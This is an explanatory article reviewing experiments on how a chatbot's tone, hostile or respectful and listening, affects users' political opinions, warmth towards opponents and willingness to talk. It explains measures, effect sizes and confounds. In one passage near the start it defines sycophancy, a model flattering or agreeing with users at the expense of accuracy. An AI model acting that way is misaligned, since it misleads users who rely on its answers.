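# The emotional tone of AI replies on divisive issues and its effect on users

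## What is the tone of an AI reply, and how is its effect measured?

The tone of an AI reply is the attitude it conveys towards the user and the subject, such as hostility, calm, respect or warmth. People now discuss elections, guns and conspiracy theories with AI chatbots, and a company that runs a chatbot can choose its tone. Psychologists and political scientists have begun to test how tone affects users' opinions and their feelings about people who disagree with them.

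Suppose a user writes, "We should ban nuclear power. Anyone who defends it is in somebody's pay." One chatbot answers, "That is nonsense. Reactors emit no carbon dioxide while they run, and they keep running at night and when the wind drops." Another answers, "I can see why this matters to you, and plenty of thoughtful people share your worry. It may still be worth weighing that reactors emit no carbon dioxide while they run, and that they keep running at night and when the wind drops." The first reply is hostile and the second is respectful, but they make the same two claims about reactors. Both are counterarguments, meaning they argue against the user's stated position.

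Tone is separate from the side a reply takes. A chatbot can agree with a user contemptuously ("Obviously. It took you long enough to notice") or disagree courteously. Tone is also separate from an emotional appeal, which is an argument that works by arousing feeling. For example, a description of a child with asthma who lives beside a coal plant is part of a reply's content, and the chatbot could deliver it coldly or gently.

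Researchers have names for several ways of sounding respectful. Hruschka and Appel's *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* describes conversational receptiveness as wording that signals openness to the other view, such as hedging, acknowledging what the other person thinks, and avoiding flat negation. The second reply does this with "I can see why" and "it may still be worth". Active listening goes further and shows non-judgmental interest through paraphrase and questions ("So what troubles you most is who funds the argument?"). Emotional validation acknowledges that a feeling is understandable, without necessarily endorsing the claim behind it. Sycophancy, by contrast, changes the content of the reply. A sycophantic model agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy, and would agree that every defender of nuclear power is paid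 to defend it.

Only a minority of people use chatbots for politics. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a September poll of 2,140 American adults, found that 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the midterm elections, and 10% to decide whom to vote for. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people worldwide use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. The share is 15 to 16% among people who place themselves very far to the left or right, probably because they follow the news more closely.

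In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) found political content in 3.9% of 4.30 million conversations from open chatbot services and public share links, which are not a representative sample of users. In the political conversations, people mostly wanted information, drafts or help with documents rather than a debate. Only a small minority of these exchanges contained an opinion, though partisan language and strong feeling were concentrated there. An experiment in which a user states a firm view and a chatbot argues back therefore reproduces a small but heated part of ordinary use.

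### What the experiments measure

Issue polarization is how far a person's opinion on an issue lies from the middle of the scale. Hruschka and Appel asked Americans to place themselves on an 11-point scale between two opposite positions and measured the distance from the midpoint, so the firmest supporter and the firmest opponent of gun regulation both score 5. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) call this attitude polarization, but other researchers use that phrase for hardening, which means becoming more extreme or more committed after meeting a counterargument. Some of the literature calls hardening backfire. Kim and colleagues also measured perceived issue polarization, which concerns where people believe the two parties stand on an issue.

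In research on conspiracy theories, the main outcome is usually certainty, or how sure a person is. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), participants rated a one-sentence summary of their own theory from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true).

Affective polarization is dislike of people on the other side. Researchers commonly measure it with a feeling thermometer, a slider from 0 (extremely cold) to 100 (extremely warm). Hruschka and Appel asked participants to rate "a person who would disagree" with them on the issue where their own view was most extreme, and the average rating before the conversation was between 36 and 39. They also asked about traits, such as whether this person is selfish or intelligent. Kim and colleagues compared participants' warmth towards their own party with their warmth towards the other. The gap between the two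 also shrinks when people cool towards their own party, so a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean more warmth towards the other party.

Researchers also measure intellectual humility, trust in the AI, and willingness to talk again, which concern what happens after the argument. Intellectual humility is recognizing that one's own belief may be wrong or incomplete, and researchers measure it by how much people agree with statements about being open to new information on the issue. They sometimes measure trust in the AI with a single question. Costello and colleagues asked about "new AI technologies like ChatGPT" before the conversation, which measures a general attitude and gives little information about trust in the particular chatbot. Questions about willingness to talk again concern either the same chatbot or a human opponent.

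These outcomes can change independently. Hruschka and Appel found that a blunt chatbot and a listening one reduced issue polarization about equally, but the listening one left users warmer towards opponents, humbler and more willing to talk to them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants' feelings towards the parties changed but their opinions on the issue did not, and they found the conversations that most improved their feelings less satisfying. A report that a chatbot "reduces polarization" is therefore of little use unless it specifies which kind.

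### The standard experiment

Most of the experiments follow the same plan. Hruschka and Appel's two experiments, which they ran in early 2025 with a total of 1,035 Americans, are a clear example. Participants first gave their opinions on four issues: the war in Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy. The researchers then selected the issue on which each participant's view was furthest from the middle. Participants explained that view in at least three sentences, which later became the opening message of the chat, and rated people who disagreed with it.

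Each participant was then randomly assigned to a chatbot, so the groups were alike on average in politics, temperament and everything else, and a later difference between them could be attributed to the chatbot. All the chatbots used the same language model, GPT-4o-mini, and differed only in their system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the conversation and that the user does not see. One prompt instructed the model to argue against the participant and avoid receptive phrases. A second instructed it to argue using those phrases, and a third also added active listening at the end of each message. The prompts listed specific wordings, so the result did not depend on how the model interpreted a general instruction to be polite.

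A model may not follow its system prompt well, so researchers run a manipulation check, a test of whether the tone differed as intended. Hruschka and Appel used software that scores receptive wording, and in the second experiment they also asked participants how well the chatbot had listened. Participants rated the listening chatbot about three and a half standard deviations higher than the blunt one, which is a very large difference.

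Each participant sent at least six messages and then answered the main questions again, while a control group had a friendly chat about firefighters. The control group is needed because scores drift even without an argument. Researchers pick people for their extreme answers, and such people tend to give milder ones when asked again (regression to the mean). In one of Costello and colleagues' experiments, belief in a conspiracy theory fell by 14.6 points after a conversation that argued against it and by 1.4 points after a conversation about something else. Researchers need the second figure to know how much of the first to discount. One of the studies in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) had no comparison group to provide such a figure. Its 500 participants rated their warmth towards the other party before and after ten minutes with a chatbot that played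 that party's supporters.

Comparing a political conversation with the firefighter chat measures the combined effect of its arguments and tone. Isolating the effect of tone requires comparing two chatbots that argue the same case in different tones. Many published effect sizes come from the first kind of comparison, and readers easily mistake them for effects of tone alone.

Participants may also guess a study's purpose and give the answers they think the researchers want. To prevent this, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, told participants that the experiment was collecting data for AI training and revealed its real aim only afterwards. In the same experiment, 44% of responses on support for democratic norms were already at the highest possible score before the conversation, so the scale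 could register a decline far more easily than an improvement.

### From scale points to effect sizes

In an invented example, four people rate their opinion from 0 to 10, where 5 is the middle, before and after a conversation.

| Opinion before | Opinion after | Extremity before | Extremity after | Fall in extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 9 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
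| 9 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The first two moved from opposite sides towards more moderate views, and the third became more extreme. The fourth switched to an equally strong view on the other side, but the measure shows no change because it doesn't record which side a view is on. Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem by counting movement towards the opposing position.

Now suppose that extremity falls by 0.8 points on average among users of a respectful chatbot and by 0.5 among users of a hostile one. The difference is 0.3 points. Whether that is much depends on how widely individual changes vary, and the usual measure of variation is the standard deviation, here 1.1. The effect size d is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation:

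d = (0.8 − 0.5) / 1.1 ≈ 0.27

Researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. If the changes follow a bell curve, a d of 0.27 means that a randomly chosen user of the respectful chatbot softened more than a randomly chosen user of the hostile one about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. The invented figures are close to those in Hruschka and Appel's experiments, where people started at an average extremity of about 4.1 and the standard deviation of the change was about 1.15.

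Studies differ, however, in what they divide by to calculate d. Costello and colleagues report a drop of 10.9 points as a d of 0.54, using the average of the standard deviations before and after the conversation. Because beliefs varied much more after the conversation, dividing by the starting standard deviation alone would have given 0.70. Zhu and colleagues divide by the variation that their statistical model leaves unexplained. Values of d from different experiments are therefore only roughly comparable, and the raw points are worth checking wherever a paper gives them.

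A finding of "no difference" needs the same care. Several of Costello and colleagues' comparisons between versions of their chatbot could reliably detect only gaps of at least 6 to 7 points, more than half the size of the full effect, so they could easily have missed a modest contribution from tone.

### Why tone is hard to isolate

The two replies about nuclear power differ in length and content as well as tone. The respectful reply has 43 words and the hostile one has 22. The respectful reply also includes the claim that plenty of thoughtful people share the user's worry, which is partial agreement. If its readers softened their views more, the reason might be the courtesy, the length or the partial agreement.

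The same thing happens in real experiments, on a larger scale. When Costello and colleagues told their model to keep its replies as short as possible while still being persuasive, the average conversation shrank from 1,226 words to 588 and the number of factual claims dropped by a third. Rapport, meaning friendly and validating talk, also fell by more than one standard deviation, although the instruction didn't mention it. An instruction to inform and not persuade also removed rapport but barely changed the number of factual claims. A third instruction, to persuade without evidence, reduced specific factual claims from about 13 per conversation to fewer than one, and the model used stories and appeals to empathy instead. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that this last prompt removes several features at once.

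Of the things that can vary along with tone, the number of facts causes the most trouble because it is so closely associated with persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a prompt to rely on information produced more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 for other prompts, and each additional claim was associated with 0.30 percentage points more persuasion. If that relation is causal, a "warm" prompt that happened to produce ten more claims would gain three percentage points from the claims, not from warmth. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a similar pattern across human and AI persuaders, with the number of claims accounting for 89% of the variation in persuasive impact between conditions. A warm chatbot may instead give fewer facts because it uses more of its words on courtesy,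 and the results would then hide a real benefit of warmth.

Sometimes a chatbot's tone and goal change together. Zhu and colleagues' adversarial chatbot opened with phrases like "No offense, but..." and tried to win, while the collaborative one looked for common ground, so a difference in their effects could come from the tone or the goal. Tone can also affect the results of a study designed to test something else. Kim and colleagues varied the chatbot's party and its stance, and they suspect that an instruction to stay civil explains part of one result. Users also change during a live conversation. Hruschka and Appel found that people who talked to a receptive chatbot wrote more receptively themselves, so after a few turns the receptive chatbot and the one it was compared with were answering different kinds of messages.

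*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) shows that simple estimates of a text's effect are biased, because any text mixes the feature under study with others. Having a language model write the texts does not solve this problem. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that a model learns which words go together in real writing, so an instruction to change one concept may also change others that usually appear with it. For example, asking for a more formal reply may also alter punctuation and emotional intensity (*Causal Inference with Unstructured Outcomes*, 2026).

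*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) defines the effect that a study of tone would ideally estimate. It splits a text X into the part of interest, a(X), and everything else, aᶜ(X). The isolated effect is the effect of changing a(X) alone, averaged over all possible variations of aᶜ(X). For tone, this means comparing warm with cold wording across replies that differ in length and number of facts. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the researcher describes aᶜ(X).

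Researchers can come closer to isolating tone in two ways. The first is to fix the claims and have a model rewrite only the wording, for instance to make it more or less angry. *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (2024) uses this method but acknowledges that the rewriting may change other features of the text. The method also suits single messages better than live conversations, where no one can write the claims in advance. The second is to vary tone and evidence separately in one experiment, with four chatbots: warm with many facts, warm with few, cold with many and cold with few. The researcher then counts the words and claims in every conversation to check that the warm and cold versions match. Checking only for receptive wording, as Hruschka and Appel did, shows that the tone changed but not whether other features changed with it.

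## Does a hostile reply harden people's views?

A chatbot that tells a user "That is nonsense" hardens the user's view only if it leaves them more committed than before, not if it merely fails to persuade them. Large experiments over the past decade have mostly failed to find hardening in response to civil arguments, although many political psychologists used to expect it from almost any challenge to a strongly held opinion. There is evidence that hostility can cause it. In *Confronting Core Issues*, Velez and Liu (2024) had a language model attack the opinions that Americans cared about most, and the hostile paragraphs hardened people slightly on some measures and not on others.

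### Motivated reasoning and the backfire debate

The older expectation came from the theory of motivated reasoning. *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) distinguishes accuracy goals, which lead people to look for the right conclusion, from partisan goals, which lead them to defend a conclusion they already hold. Political ideas are "hot" for most people: a feeling about a politician or policy comes to mind before any facts do, and it pushes them towards defending their view. Taber and Lodge think that people try to be fair but often can't, not that they knowingly deceive themselves.

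Taber and Lodge predicted three biases. People would rate arguments for their own side as stronger, work harder to find fault with opposing arguments, and prefer to read sources they agree with. If someone reads four arguments on each side, accepts the four that support their view and thinks of a rebuttal to each of the others, they end up with eight new reasons to hold that view. Reading both sides should therefore make opinions more extreme. Taber and Lodge expected this most among people with strong opinions, who are more motivated to defend them, and among the politically knowledgeable, who can think of more rebuttals.

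Taber and Lodge tested the theory on two groups of 126 and 136 students, using arguments about gun control and affirmative action from real interest groups. Although students were told to be even-handed, the most knowledgeable chose like-minded sources 70 to 75% of the time. To detect hardening, Taber and Lodge calculated the slope relating students' later positions to their earlier ones. A slope above 1 means that positions became more extreme, and the most knowledgeable third had a slope of 1.27 after rating arguments about affirmative action. But that third had only 44 students, and some of the slopes for gun control were significant only at the lenient 10% level. There was also no comparison group that read no arguments.

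In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported a similar effect for factual beliefs. Conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that such weapons had been found. This became known as the backfire effect. According to Velez and Liu, Wood and Porter tested 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,000 people for *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2016) and could not reproduce it.

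Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, looked for hardening of opinions as well as beliefs. They defined it for a single person i, whose support for a policy is Y:

τᵢ = Yᵢ(after evidence against the policy) − Yᵢ(after no evidence)

Backlash occurs when evidence against a policy increases a person's support for it. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the evidence, so Guess and Coppock compared group averages, separately for supporters and opponents. Their three experiments covered gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment, with 2,122 participants in the first and, according to the paper's later *Errata*, 1,169 and 686 in the others. The first began about ten days after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, when feelings about guns were strong. Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimates showed average views moving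 in the direction of the evidence, though only 11 were statistically significant. Guess and Coppock concluded that backlash is "the exception, not the rule", but acknowledged that an average can hide a minority of people whose views harden.

A defender of motivated reasoning could still object that many participants didn't care much about the minimum wage, and that a graph or explanatory video is too mild to provoke anyone. In *The Fairest Test*, an essay about the project, Velez describes designing the experiments to meet these objections after imagining Taber and Lodge making them.

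### Civil arguments against people's strongest opinions

Velez and Liu asked participants to name a political issue they cared deeply about and state their position. One person wrote that Congress should address healthcare costs. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, condensed each answer into one sentence beginning "I believe that". Participants rated their agreement with the sentence from 1 to 7 and their certainty from 0 to 100. The model then wrote arguments for and against that sentence, so both the agreement scale and the arguments concerned the participant's own view. Abortion and healthcare came up often, but no topic made up more than a quarter of the answers.

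In Experiment 1, 1,782 people read one-sentence arguments (four for their position, four against it, or two of each) and wrote down their thoughts about each one. The researchers asked some to set their feelings aside and judge the truth of each statement, and the rest to consider how it fitted their existing beliefs, which should have encouraged partisan reasoning. Even so, people who read only opposing arguments ended up within 0.03 points of those who read only supporting ones on the 7-point scale. The only clear change was that certainty fell by 0.9 points among people who read mixed arguments with the partisan instruction.

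People tend to repeat an answer they gave a few minutes earlier, so in Experiment 2 the researchers left a week between the first ratings and the arguments. Strength of opinion again hardly changed. On a more detailed certainty scale, from 1 to 9, people asked to be accurate were 0.17 to 0.18 points less certain after opposing or mixed arguments than after supporting ones.

In Experiment 1, participants did argue back, dismissing about 9% of the arguments when all of them supported their view and about 25% when all opposed it. This is the resistance that Taber and Lodge describe, but the expected hardening of views did not appear.

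Velez and Liu used a stronger text in Experiment 3, which had 2,000 participants. They told a newer version of the model to write a "passionate rebuttal" from someone who "strongly disagrees" with the participant. The comparison group read an unrelated passage written like a news story. The rebuttal lowered strength of opinion by 0.51 points on the 7-point scale, or about a quarter of a standard deviation, and left certainty unchanged. Politically knowledgeable people softened most, although Taber and Lodge had expected them to be the most resistant. The effect was 0.43 points larger in the most knowledgeable third of participants than in the least knowledgeable third.

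These rebuttals were forceful but not insulting, and some began with a concession. For example, a participant who wanted universal healthcare read a reply that began with agreement that healthcare should be a priority, then attacked the cost of a universal system. Firm disagreement therefore didn't harden people's opinions in this study, even those they cared deeply about.

### Hostile arguments and new scales

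Hardening was difficult to detect in the first experiments because most participants started at or near the top of the scales. In Experiment 1, average certainty was 97 out of 100 before anyone read an argument, and the 71% of participants who chose 100 couldn't go higher. The 7-point scale had the same problem, since most participants strongly agreed with a sentence that summarized their own words.

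Velez and Liu therefore tested four new measures on 338 people and kept two. Attitude defense is how willing people are to defend their position in situations such as a public interview or a campus speech. Attitude extremity is how much they would sacrifice for their position, for instance by ending a friendship or going to jail. Both are scored from 1 to 7. In Experiment 4, about 13% of participants had the top score for defense and fewer than 1% had it for extremity, so most participants' scores could still rise. Hruschka and Appel measured extremity differently, as distance from the middle of an opinion scale.

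In Experiment 4, run in October 2023 with 2,017 participants, the researchers asked the model for an "emotionally charged" paragraph that "directly attacks what the person said". A supporter of free public college read that the idea was "absolutely absurd" and that it was time to "stop expecting handouts". Readers of the hostile paragraphs scored 0.19 points higher on defense and 0.18 points higher on extremity than people who read an unrelated text. Each difference is about 3% of the scale's length.

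Experiment 4 had no civil version, so a counterargument of any tone might have produced the same rise. Experiment 5, run later that month with 1,922 participants, added a civil version modeled on the rebuttals in Experiment 3. The table shows each version's effect in scale points, compared with the unrelated text.

| Measure | Hostile, Experiment 4 | Hostile, Experiment 5 | Civil, Experiment 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
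| Attitude defense | +0.19 | −0.02 | −0.22 |
| Attitude extremity | +0.18 | +0.20 | +0.09 |

The hostile paragraph again made people's views more extreme, by almost the same amount as before, but this time it didn't change how willing they were to defend them. The civil paragraph made people less willing to defend their views. It also made their views slightly more extreme, though chance could easily explain a change of that size.

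### How much of the effect is due to hostility?

Velez and Liu conclude that vitriolic arguments were "uniquely polarizing". The result for extremity supports this, since it appeared in two separate samples. The result for defense is weaker. Averaging the two experiments' estimates, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a rise of about 0.11 points, at the edge of statistical significance.

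These figures also include the effect of being contradicted at all. The effect of hostility is the gap between the hostile and civil versions in Experiment 5:

defense: −0.02 − (−0.22) = 0.20

extremity: 0.20 − 0.09 = 0.11

The paper doesn't test these gaps directly, but its figures allow a rough check. The standard error, which is the typical size of chance variation in an estimate, was 0.09 for defense and 0.07 for extremity. If the three groups were similar in size and spread, the gaps have about the same standard errors. With the usual margin of two standard errors, the gaps are 0.20 ± 0.18 for defense and 0.11 ± 0.14 for extremity. The gap in defense is probably real, but the gap in extremity could be zero.

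On defense, where the effects of the two tones clearly differed, the civil argument softened people and the hostile one left them unchanged. On extremity, the hostile argument hardened people, but it may not have done so more than the civil one. The experiment is therefore better evidence that hostility loses the softening effect of a civil argument than that hostility itself hardens people's views.

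The two versions also differed in more than tone. The model was instructed to make the hostile replies emotionally charged as well as attacking, so they combined emotional appeals with hostility. It also gave different reasons in each version. When a participant proposed moving money from the military to fighting pollution, the civil reply mentioned military jobs and asked for a balance between the two goals. The hostile reply argued that money alone can't solve pollution and called the suggestion "reckless". Some civil replies were sharp too. One called a participant's claim that the Justice Department had become a political weapon "baseless". OpenAI's content filter kept derogatory terms out of the hostile replies, so the experiments did not test the worst abuse that people meet online.

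The new measures may also reflect anger rather than a change in opinion. Someone who has just read an insult may say in anger that they would end a friendship over the issue, even if their opinion of the policy hasn't changed. Participants answered in the same survey in which they read the paragraph, and anger can fade within hours. Comparing Experiments 3 and 4 can't settle the matter, because both the tone and the scales changed between them.

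*Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) isolates tone more neatly, but in a simulation where language models played the users of a social network. One user posted the same praise of remote work either alone or with an added sentence saying that anyone who disagreed "just isn't paying attention". On average, the simulated readers who disagreed moved 0.23 points towards the writer after the plain post and 0.06 after the aggressive one. Hostility removed most of the persuasion but did not reverse it, much as it did for attitude defense in Experiment 5. Since the readers were language models, the result is at most a prediction about people.

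### Why hostility might harden views

Motivated reasoning is one possible explanation. Taber and Lodge suspected that earlier researchers had missed hardening because their arguments were too unemotional, and Velez and Liu's results are consistent with that. The results are less consistent with a stronger version of the theory, proposed by Lodge and Taber in 2013, in which merely encountering a political idea can trigger defensive reasoning. If that usually happened, the civil arguments should have hardened people's views too.

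Another explanation is reactance, the urge to push back when someone seems to be telling you what to think. Velez and Liu cite earlier research in which emotional or insulting arguments had "boomerang" effects, moving people away from the position the argument recommended. Reactance depends on feeling pushed, so a courteous reply could also provoke it if it kept insisting that the user change position.

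Velez and Liu suggest a tit-for-tat process. People may copy the style they meet, so that an aggressive argument draws an aggressive answer and both sides become more entrenched. There is evidence that people copy a receptive style. *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict*, which draws on a combined sample of 17,184, reports that receptive wording passes from one side of a disagreement to the other. Hruschka and Appel saw the same thing among people talking to a receptive chatbot.

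If tit-for-tat explains the hardening, users' own messages in a live conversation should turn hostile before their opinions harden, whereas if reactance explains it, pressure should matter more than rudeness. Velez and Liu's experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations because participants read a single paragraph and couldn't reply to it.

### Hostility from a known chatbot

Participants in these experiments learned only at the end that a model had written the arguments. Many probably imagined a human author, especially when a reply was written in the first person. Chatbot users know that an insult comes from software, which might make it hurt less or make it seem like the policy of the company behind the chatbot.

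Research on less hostile messages is mixed on whether people respond differently when they think an AI wrote the message. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments by Zakary Tormala and colleagues in which everyone read the same counterargument, and people were more receptive when they believed AI had written it. But *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, published in Tech Policy Press, reports a study that found little evidence that persuasion depended on the source being an AI.

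Users seem to be less persuaded by a chatbot they believe is politically biased against them. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 people talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the model was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%. A hostile reply may also persuade less if users take it as a sign of the same bias. But people who saw the warning still moved toward ChatGPT's position on average, so the study doesn't show that their views hardened.

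Live chatbots have also been unpleasant in milder ways without hardening people's views on average. Hruschka and Appel's blunt chatbot reduced issue polarization. Polarization also fell after conversations with Zhu and colleagues' adversarial chatbot, although some of the 469 participants were arguing for a side they didn't support. Sarcasm is closer to the tone of Velez and Liu's paragraphs, and The Decoder's *Respect instead of sarcasm* describes an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote sarcastic and respectful versions of counterarguments.

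## Does a respectful, listening tone change minds or only feelings and manners?

People who receive a respectful counterargument reply more politely and think better of their opponents than people who receive a blunt or sarcastic one, but the two groups end up with similar opinions on the issue. The main evidence comes from two studies. Hruschka and Appel had people talk live with a chatbot, which resembles ordinary use but lets tone and content change together. Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025), in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, asked people to answer a single message, which is less realistic but let them vary tone and evidence separately.

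### A blunt chatbot and a listening one

Hruschka and Appel started from a 1990s theory called "computers are social actors", which holds that people apply the habits of human conversation to any machine that gives social cues, such as fluent language. If so, a good-natured disagreement with a chatbot might improve people's feelings about human opponents, as one with a person can. The researchers told participants that they would be talking to an AI, labelled its messages "AI" and gave it no name or picture.

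The first experiment had 508 participants, all Democrats or Republicans. The second had 527, recruited to resemble the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. Both included the blunt chatbot, the listening chatbot and the chat about firefighters. The first also included a chatbot that used receptive wording without active listening, which in practice mostly meant that it didn't ask questions. The researchers dropped this version from the second experiment to make the other groups larger.

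Across the two experiments combined, both of the main arguing chatbots made opinions less extreme than the firefighter chat did. The blunt chatbot (d = 0.28) and the listening one (d = 0.27) each had an effect of roughly 0.3 points on a 0-to-5 extremity scale. This result depends on combining the experiments, because the first alone didn't show a clear effect on opinions.

In the direct comparison, the blunt and listening chatbots differed by only 0.04 standard deviations. The margin of error rules out a gap much larger than 0.2, though even 0.2 would be most of the whole conversation's effect of 0.27. The experiments show that a listening tone has no large advantage in changing opinions, but a modest advantage or disadvantage remains possible. In the second experiment, people's general attitude to AI made no clear difference to how far their opinions moved.

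The chatbots differed much more in their effects on feelings. The table gives d for the two experiments combined. A positive d means the listening chatbot did better.

| Outcome | Listening chatbot compared with firefighter chat | Listening chatbot compared with blunt chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Less extreme opinion | 0.27 | about 0 |
| Better view of an opponent's character | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Warmth towards an opponent | 0.23 | 0.55 |
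| Willingness to talk to a human opponent | not reported | 0.29 |
| Willingness to talk to the same AI again | not reported | 1.35 |

The figures for warmth also indicate what the blunt chatbot did. The listening chatbot beat the firefighter chat by 0.23 and the blunt chatbot by 0.55, so the blunt chatbot must have left people about 0.32 standard deviations colder than the firefighter chat:

0.23 − 0.55 = −0.32

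More than half of the 0.55 gap therefore comes from the harm done by bluntness, and the rest from the benefit of listening. The same subtraction for the character ratings gives zero, which suggests that the blunt chatbot didn't change how selfish or intelligent people thought their opponents were. Hruschka and Appel warn that an unreceptive chatbot could increase polarization.

Results for the chatbot that was receptive but asked no questions support this reading. People who talked to it felt warmer towards opponents than users of the blunt chatbot did (d = 0.55), but no warmer than people who had chatted about firefighters (d = −0.01). Its 0.21 advantage over the firefighter chat in the character ratings could be due to chance. Receptive wording alone seems to have kept the argument from worsening people's feelings towards opponents, but it doesn't seem to have improved them.

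The questions may have made the difference. Earlier research on human conversation, cited by Hruschka and Appel, found that people reflect more open-mindedly on their own views when someone listens well to them. But the researchers say they can't closely compare the two techniques with this design, because the listening chatbot also used receptive wording. No version combined questions with blunt wording, so the experiments don't show whether questions would help without receptive wording.

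Feelings also changed little in absolute terms. Across all groups, average warmth towards an opponent rose by about 2 points out of 100 in each experiment, to 38 in the first and 41 in the second, so the average participant still felt rather cold towards someone who disagreed.

### How the listening tone might work

Hruschka and Appel also tested several mediators (intermediate steps through which a cause may have its effect), including intellectual humility. The listening chatbot increased humility by about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.26), and people who became humbler also tended to moderate their opinions.

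The size of this route is the product of its two steps. In the second experiment, the listening chatbot raised humility by 0.14 points above the average of the three groups, on a 7-point scale. Each additional point of humility went with a further 0.29-point fall in extremity:

0.14 × 0.29 ≈ 0.04

A contribution of 0.04 points is small compared with the average fall in extremity of 0.63 points in that experiment. The link between humility and lower extremity is also only a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned the chatbots but could not randomly assign humility. People whose opinions had already softened may have then described themselves as more open. The blunt chatbot reduced extremity just as much, although its users scored below average on the change in humility, so much of the persuasion must have worked in some other way, probably through the arguments.

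The proposed mediator for feelings was "positivity resonance", a sense of shared good feeling and mutual care. Participants reported more of it with the listening chatbot, and those who reported more rated opponents' character slightly better. The indirect effect on warmth through positivity resonance was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Hruschka and Appel note that an AI can't, by definition, return such a feeling, so the questions measured only the user's side.

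The large effect on willingness to talk to the AI again (d = 1.35) is unsurprising, since few people would seek out a chatbot that flatly contradicts them. The smaller effect on willingness to talk to a human opponent (d = 0.29) is more interesting because it extends beyond the AI. The researchers attribute both effects to how humble the AI seemed. In the second experiment, users rated the listening chatbot's humility one point above average on a 7-point scale, and each additional point was associated with 0.83 points more willingness to talk to the AI and 0.26 points more willingness to talk to a human opponent.

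However, participants answered both questions only after the conversation, and the researchers compared only the listening and blunt chatbots, so the difference may have arisen because the blunt chatbot put people off, not because the listening one encouraged them. Participants also only stated their intentions, and nobody went on to talk to an opponent. The researchers measured everything in one session, so they could not tell whether any effects lasted.

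### Separating respect from evidence

In the chatbot experiments, one prompt produced both the tone and the arguments, so the listening chatbot may also have argued differently. Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues avoided this problem by building each counterargument from separate parts. In the summer of 2023 they recruited supporters of the main parties in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants imagined writing a social media post about a political issue that mattered to them, and gave their position and reasons. They then read and answered a reply that seemed to come from another user but was written by GPT-4. The main analysis covers 3,303 people.

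The reply varied in four ways, each chosen at random.

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Tone | respectful ("with respect") or disrespectful ("Oh brilliant!", "Utter nonsense") |
| Justification | factual evidence, or an expression of anger, sadness or frustration without an argument |
| Compromise | open to further discussion, or doubtful that compromise is possible |
| Party | same party as the participant, opposing party, or none mentioned |

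A participant who wanted to ban nuclear power might therefore have read a reply like this invented one: "Oh brilliant, switch off the reactors. As a Republican, I think you're wrong. Reactors emit no carbon dioxide while they run. We clearly disagree, but I'm open to talking about it." This reply is disrespectful but offers evidence and compromise.

The model wrote the sentences for each feature in response to a separate prompt, and the researchers joined them. The evidence was therefore no weaker or shorter when the tone was rude, which makes this a much cleaner test of tone than most. But this design limited the disrespect to a sentence or two. The comparison on justification is also uneven, because the emotional version gave no reason for disagreeing. It shows the value of evidence over a display of feeling, but does not test evidence against an emotional argument.

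### Better replies, unchanged positions

Three coders counted a participant's answer as high quality if it either gave a clear reason for the participant's position or showed willingness to compromise, and contained no disrespect or attack on a party. Respect raised the share of high-quality answers by nine percentage points, evidence by six and openness to compromise by five. Leaving out the writer's party added another four or five points. Even a writer from the participant's own party received fewer high-quality answers than one who mentioned no party.

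Added together, these effects raise the share of high-quality answers from 24% for the worst combination to 47% for the best. This estimate assumes that the features don't strengthen or weaken one another, and the researchers found no evidence that they do. Among the roughly 150 people who received each of these combinations, the shares were 29% and 47%, so the increase may be closer to 1.6-fold than twofold. Part of the increase also comes from the definition of high quality, which excludes rude answers. A respectful message can therefore raise the share by drawing politer answers, even if their reasoning is no better.

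Respect and evidence made participants more open to other views, but compromise and party did not. The researchers measured openness by asking whether there are valid reasons to disagree on the issue, whether people who disagree are less intelligent, and whether those people know what they are talking about. Two of the three questions are about opponents, so the result is close to the improved character ratings in Hruschka and Appel's experiments and doesn't mean that people were more ready to change their own minds. Half of the participants clicked a link in the survey to more information about arguments on the issue, and none of the four features changed that share.

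None of the features changed how strongly people agreed with their original position or how certain they were. The researchers had the model summarize each position in strong terms, such as "must" or "in all circumstances", so that fewer people would start at the top of the scale and a change would be easier to detect.

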